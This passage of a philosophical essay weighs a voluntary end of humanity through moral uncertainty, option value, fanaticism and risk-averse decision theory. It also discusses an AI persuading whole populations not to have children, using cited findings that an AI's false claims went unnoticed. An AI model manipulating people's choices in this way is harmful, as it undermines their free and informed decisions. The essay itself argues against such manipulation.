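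Convincing everyone would not show that the argument was sound. In the contest between AI and human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

### One persuader instead of many

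People have always influenced one another's decisions about children by imperfect means. Parents hint that they would like grandchildren, and friends warn that you'll regret waiting. Häyry and Sukenick think that upbringing manipulates people into wanting children in the first place. If every influence of this kind made a choice unfree, hardly anyone would have become a parent freely. Shlomo Cohen even argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since much of it helps people get along. So it would be unfair to hold an AI to a standard that people don't meet themselves.

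This doesn't excuse an AI that manipulates people on purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

A single AI persuader would also differ from many human ones because its mistakes would reach everybody. Suppose 1,000 advisers each advise 8.2 million people, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly convincing them not to have children. On average, 100 advisers go wrong and mislead 820 million people, while the other 7.4 billion keep humanity going. If one AI advises everyone and has the same 10 percent chance of error, it also misleads 820 million people on average, but there is a 10 percent chance that it misleads all 8.2 billion and humanity ends.

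An equivalence theorist who adds up individual losses will see little difference between the two arrangements, apart from the hardships of the last generation. A further-loss theorist will care that using the AI raises the chance of extinction from practically nothing to one in ten. She would prefer the human advisers even if the AI were ten times as reliable.

Rival AIs could restore some of the disagreement if they didn't all make the same mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions their models argue for. People who relied on AI might also become worse at spotting errors themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed participants for four weeks while an AI helped them tell true information from false. Their accuracy when judging without its help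 later in each session fell steadily over the four weeks, though tiredness may explain part of the decline.

An AI that cared whether people chose freely could state its aim, argue at a human pace and help its best opponents make their case. It would probably persuade fewer people that way. The contest with the debaters suggests that arguing at a human pace would be enough to erase the AI's advantage over them.

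## Acting while unsure which view is right

An AI that helped its best opponents make their case would probably leave many people undecided about whether the end of humanity would be bad. Someone might think the absence of happy future lives is most likely no loss, yet suspect that Parfit was right that it is, and be unable to dismiss Benatar. She could stay undecided if this were only a philosophical question, but she belongs to a population that is deciding whether to have children, so she has to act, and a collective decision to have none would be permanent.

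### Keeping the choice open

If humanity continues, it can still choose to end later, but extinction is irreversible. Continuing therefore has option value, the value of being able to choose later, when we may know more. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that our present ideas about what makes outcomes good may well be confused, so we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He hopes our descendants will have sounder judgement, more resources, a greater ability to coordinate, and uncorrupted values.

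He is writing mainly about catastrophes, but one of his examples fits a voluntary ending well. In it, a reliable genie offers to grant humanity any wish about its future. Even a unanimous wish could be unwise, and a future that looked best at the time might turn out to be dismal.

Bostrom also points out that if we are unsure whether something would be bad, but sure that it wouldn't be good, we have a reason to avoid it. That reason is enough for someone who is unsure only whether an equivalence view or a further-loss view is right. On both views, a voluntary end of humanity would do no good apart from whatever the living gain by not having children, and it might be very bad. The choice becomes difficult only if she thinks pro-extinctionists might be right.

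### Averaging over the views

Someone unsure which view is right could act on the one she finds most credible. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, object that if she has only 10 percent confidence in that view, she might choose an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she gives equivalence views 60 percent of her confidence and further-loss views 30 percent, she would act on equivalence. If she splits equivalence views into three versions with 20 percent each, she would act on further loss, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

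Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We multiply the value of an option on each theory by our credence in that theory (our degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) and add up the results to get its expected moral value. Here is an example for the ideal voluntary ending, with continuing set at zero:

| View | Credence | Value of ending | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
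| Equivalence | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Further-loss | 0.3 | −100 | −30 |
| Pro-extinctionist | 0.1 | +100 | +10 |

The ending scores −20, so humanity should continue, even though this person thinks it 70 percent likely that ending would be no worse than continuing. If the stakes on the pro-extinctionist view were 400 instead of 100, the last row would contribute +40 and the total would be +10, so humanity should end. The verdict changes once those stakes exceed 300.

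The 0.6 makes no difference to the verdict. With credences of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the totals would be −2 and +1, which are closer to zero but have the same signs. As Greaves and Ord note, a theory on which all the options are equally good doesn't affect the decision even if we give it a credence of 0.999. So an equivalence theorist who has a little doubt and accepts this method has to decide based on views she thinks are almost certainly false.

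The zero in the first row is also questionable. Equivalence theorists have trouble defending the claim that an empty future is exactly as good as every happy one, and are better off calling the two incomparable. Greaves and Ord set aside theories with incomparable outcomes because they have little idea how to include such theories. The table therefore represents only the version of the equivalence view that is hardest to defend.

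### Comparing the stakes

The bigger question is what it means for the stakes to be 400 on one view and 100 on another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between four people with a welfare of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The average is 25 lower in the larger group, and the total is 200 higher. With equal credence in the average and total views, the larger group seems to win by

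½ × (−25) + ½ × 200 = 87.5

But the average view determines only how outcomes compare. Multiplying all its values by a million would leave those comparisons unchanged, and the smaller group would then win easily. Some philosophers, including Broome, conclude that there is no fact about how the stakes on one theory compare with those on another, which would make the sum of −20 meaningless.

One reply is to use something the theories have in common as a shared unit. This works quite well for the Total View and a view on which only existing people count, since both count benefits to existing people and differ only about everyone else. It works less well for comparing a further-loss theorist with a pro-extinctionist who gives suffering four times as much weight relative to happiness. We could assume that both give happiness the same weight, so that he counts suffering four times over, or that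 both give suffering the same weight, so that he counts happiness at a quarter of its usual weight. His stakes are four times as large on the first assumption as on the second, which could be the whole difference between 100 and 400. It is hard to see what would make either assumption correct.

Another reply is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence. Mogensen observes that, in a choice between just two options, one way of doing this makes it impossible for more to be at stake on one theory than on another. The pro-extinctionist's 400 would shrink to match the further-loss theorist's 100, and humanity should continue because the credence in the further-loss theory, 0.3, is higher than the 0.1 in pro-extinctionism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, thinks this gives up too much because it makes the method insensitive to the stakes. Averaging was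 appealing because it allowed a small chance of doing something terrible to outweigh a large chance of doing something slightly good.

Greaves and Ord mention a third possibility, that all theories measure value on a single scale, so that there are many versions of the pro-extinctionist view, some with stakes of 100 and some with 400. This makes the sum meaningful, but we need a credence for each version, and the views themselves don't determine what it should be.

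### When the largest number wins

If stakes can be compared across moral views, a view on which the stakes are enormous can determine what someone should do almost regardless of how likely that view is to be true. Greaves and Ord imagine that every living person could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. They assume that humanity would last a million years if it avoided imminent extinction, with 7 billion new people each century. On the Total View, the sacrifice prevents an expected loss of 700 million lives, while the wellbeing given up is equivalent to 7 million lives. Someone should therefore support the sacrifice even if she has only about a hundredth as much credence in the Total View as in the view that only existing people count.

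A voluntary ending makes extinction certain, so the ratio is far more extreme. Suppose childlessness would make each of 7 billion people 0.1 percent better off. Together they would gain the equivalent of 7 million lives, while on the Total View 70 trillion lives would be lost. A credence in the Total View just one ten-millionth of the credence in the rival view would then rule out the ending. Hardly anyone who is confident that missing lives are no loss would accept that such a small doubt should decide what they do.

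Baker compares this to a mugger who promises an astronomical amount of good in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough figure, handing it over has a higher expected value than keeping it. An upper limit on the stakes would block the argument, but Baker points out that the limit has to apply to every theory in which we have any credence, and the Total View has no such limit. Infinite stakes are worse, because if we have some credence in a theory on which an act is infinitely good and some in a theory on which it is infinitely bad, the act's expected value may be undefined.

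William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend averaging, reply that tiny chances of huge payoffs also cause trouble when we are uncertain only about facts, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts this. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) instead treats the problem as one of social welfare, with the theories as members of a society whose interests we must combine, and proposes methods that stop extreme stakes from dominating. A simple vote weighted by credence would also stop this. In the example, a credence of 0.3 would count against the ending and 0.1 in favour, however much the pro-extinctionist thinks is at stake.

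Enormous stakes don't always favour survival. Greaves and Ord say that a rival could resist the Total View only if its opposing stakes also grew without limit with the future population, and they doubt that any serious theory meets this condition. But a pro-extinctionist who adds up the harm to every future person seems to hold such a theory, and Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, notes that asymmetric views can be unbounded as well. Someone with some credence in both the Total View and an unbounded rival has to compare two enormous values, so they can't avoid the dispute about common units.

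### Would later people stop if they should?

Option value can favour waiting even when averaging favours ending. Take the version of the example in which ending now scores +10. Suppose people wait until they know which view is true, and waiting uses up a quarter of the 400 that an ending would be worth if pro-extinctionists are right. If those people would then stop whenever they should, waiting scores

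0.1 × 300 = 30

which is three times the score for ending now. If there is only a one in five chance that they would stop when they should, waiting scores 6 and ending now is better. Waiting comes out ahead only if that chance is more than one in three. (This assumes that they wouldn't end humanity by mistake.)

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* gives a reason to think the chance is low. The futures that people would most want to end are dystopias, and their inhabitants are unlikely to have the freedom, goodwill or coordination to end them, since a society with all three probably wouldn't be a dystopia. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected badness of the future comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI. It also quotes Lukas Gloor's remark that option value guarantees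 good decisions only where they are least needed, when thoughtful altruists are already in charge. Gloor still gives option value some weight, since even careful people might discover they had been wrong about what to avoid.

Waiting could also do harm if things go fairly well. If ordinary lives contain as much suffering as Benatar believes, each extra century produces billions more victims, and no later decision can undo their suffering.

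Later generations may not be better judges. One reader of the post observes that the argument works best for an individual keeping their own options open, because humanity as a whole might use its freedom to punish outsiders or to accept terrible suffering for some great good. There is also a selection effect, since people who become convinced that they shouldn't have children don't raise anyone to share that belief. Later generations will mostly have been raised by people who disagreed with them, so if those generations decide to continue, that may be weak evidence that continuing is right.

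The usual argument overlooks that waiting might close off a voluntary ending, just as ending closes off survival. An abrupt ending needs near-unanimous agreement, and if today's people had that and chose to wait, their children might never have it. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, adds that coordination would become even harder if people settled distant planets before thinking these matters through. Waiting is still less final than ending, because people who wait have at least some chance of changing course.

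### Two kinds of caution

Option value appeals to people who are cautious about permanent mistakes. Caution about bad outcomes can point the other way. Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which a rational person may give extra weight to the worst things that could happen. On one version, we start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of the chance of getting at least that much. For an even chance of +100 or −60, the expected value is +20, but the risk-weighted value is

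−60 + (160 × 0.5<sup>2</sup>) = −20

A cautious person would refuse this bet, and might refuse to bet on humanity's future for the same reason. Richard Pettigrew makes this kind of argument using a model that Mogensen sets out, in which one unit is a year of life at a very high level of welfare.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |
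| Long and very happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Mediocre, or happy but short | Almost 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction this century | 1% | 10<sup>4</sup> |

By ordinary expected value, survival is much better than extinction, because the very happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Squaring cuts the happy future's contribution from 10<sup>14</sup> to about 10<sup>9</sup> and doubles the miserable future's to about −2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which makes extinction the better option. Mogensen reports the same result even for people who are considerably less cautious.

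The model leaves out the possibility that people could choose extinction later, which would make the miserable future less likely to run its course. For survival to be the better bet again on these figures, people would have to cut short about 95 percent of miserable futures before much harm was done. That is a lot to expect if miserable futures are the hardest to stop.

Mogensen also objects that Pettigrew's model treats extinction as safe. Animals would remain after a voluntary ending, and nobody knows how their lives would go or how much happiness and misery there is elsewhere in the universe. This background uncertainty can make a gamble more acceptable to a cautious person. Suppose she can have 2 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 1 or 4, and she weights any gain above the worst outcome by the square of its chance. The gamble is worth 1.75 to her, so she takes the 2. But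 if the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the overall value is about 5.57 with the gamble and 5.4 without it, so she should gamble. Mogensen adds a very large uncertain background to Pettigrew's model and finds that even extremely cautious people should then prefer survival.

Buchak also argues that we *ought* to be cautious on behalf of future people. Since we don't know what risks they would accept, we should take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject. Mogensen replies that this argument fails when our choice determines whether those people exist. We can't work out how good a gamble is for a person who doesn't exist in some of its outcomes, because that person has no level of welfare in those outcomes. A voluntary end of humanity is the extreme case, since if we chose it, none of the people we were being cautious for would exist.

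### How long to wait

Option value gives a population a reason to delay a voluntary ending to the extent that its members are unsure and expect to learn something. This doesn't imply that the ending would be bad, since the same reason applied in the example where ending humanity scored +10. If future people became convinced that *L* was zero or negative, they could end humanity then.

The argument for keeping the choice open does not require most people to have children, since a few tens of thousands of willing parents would be enough. A slow decline would also keep the choice open for about a thousand years, whereas an abrupt end to births would remove it within fifty. The argument therefore counts heavily against ending births all at once, but hardly at all against letting the population shrink for the next few centuries.

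If no one wants children, some people have to bear a real burden to keep the choice open, and the value of waiting has to justify that burden. Each later generation could use the same argument to wait again. There must be a separate reason to expect better judgement from each delay, or humanity would keep postponing the decision until, as Handfield expects, conditions became so bad that it ought to stop. A population that had debated the question for 10,000 years without getting closer to an answer would have little option value left to protect.
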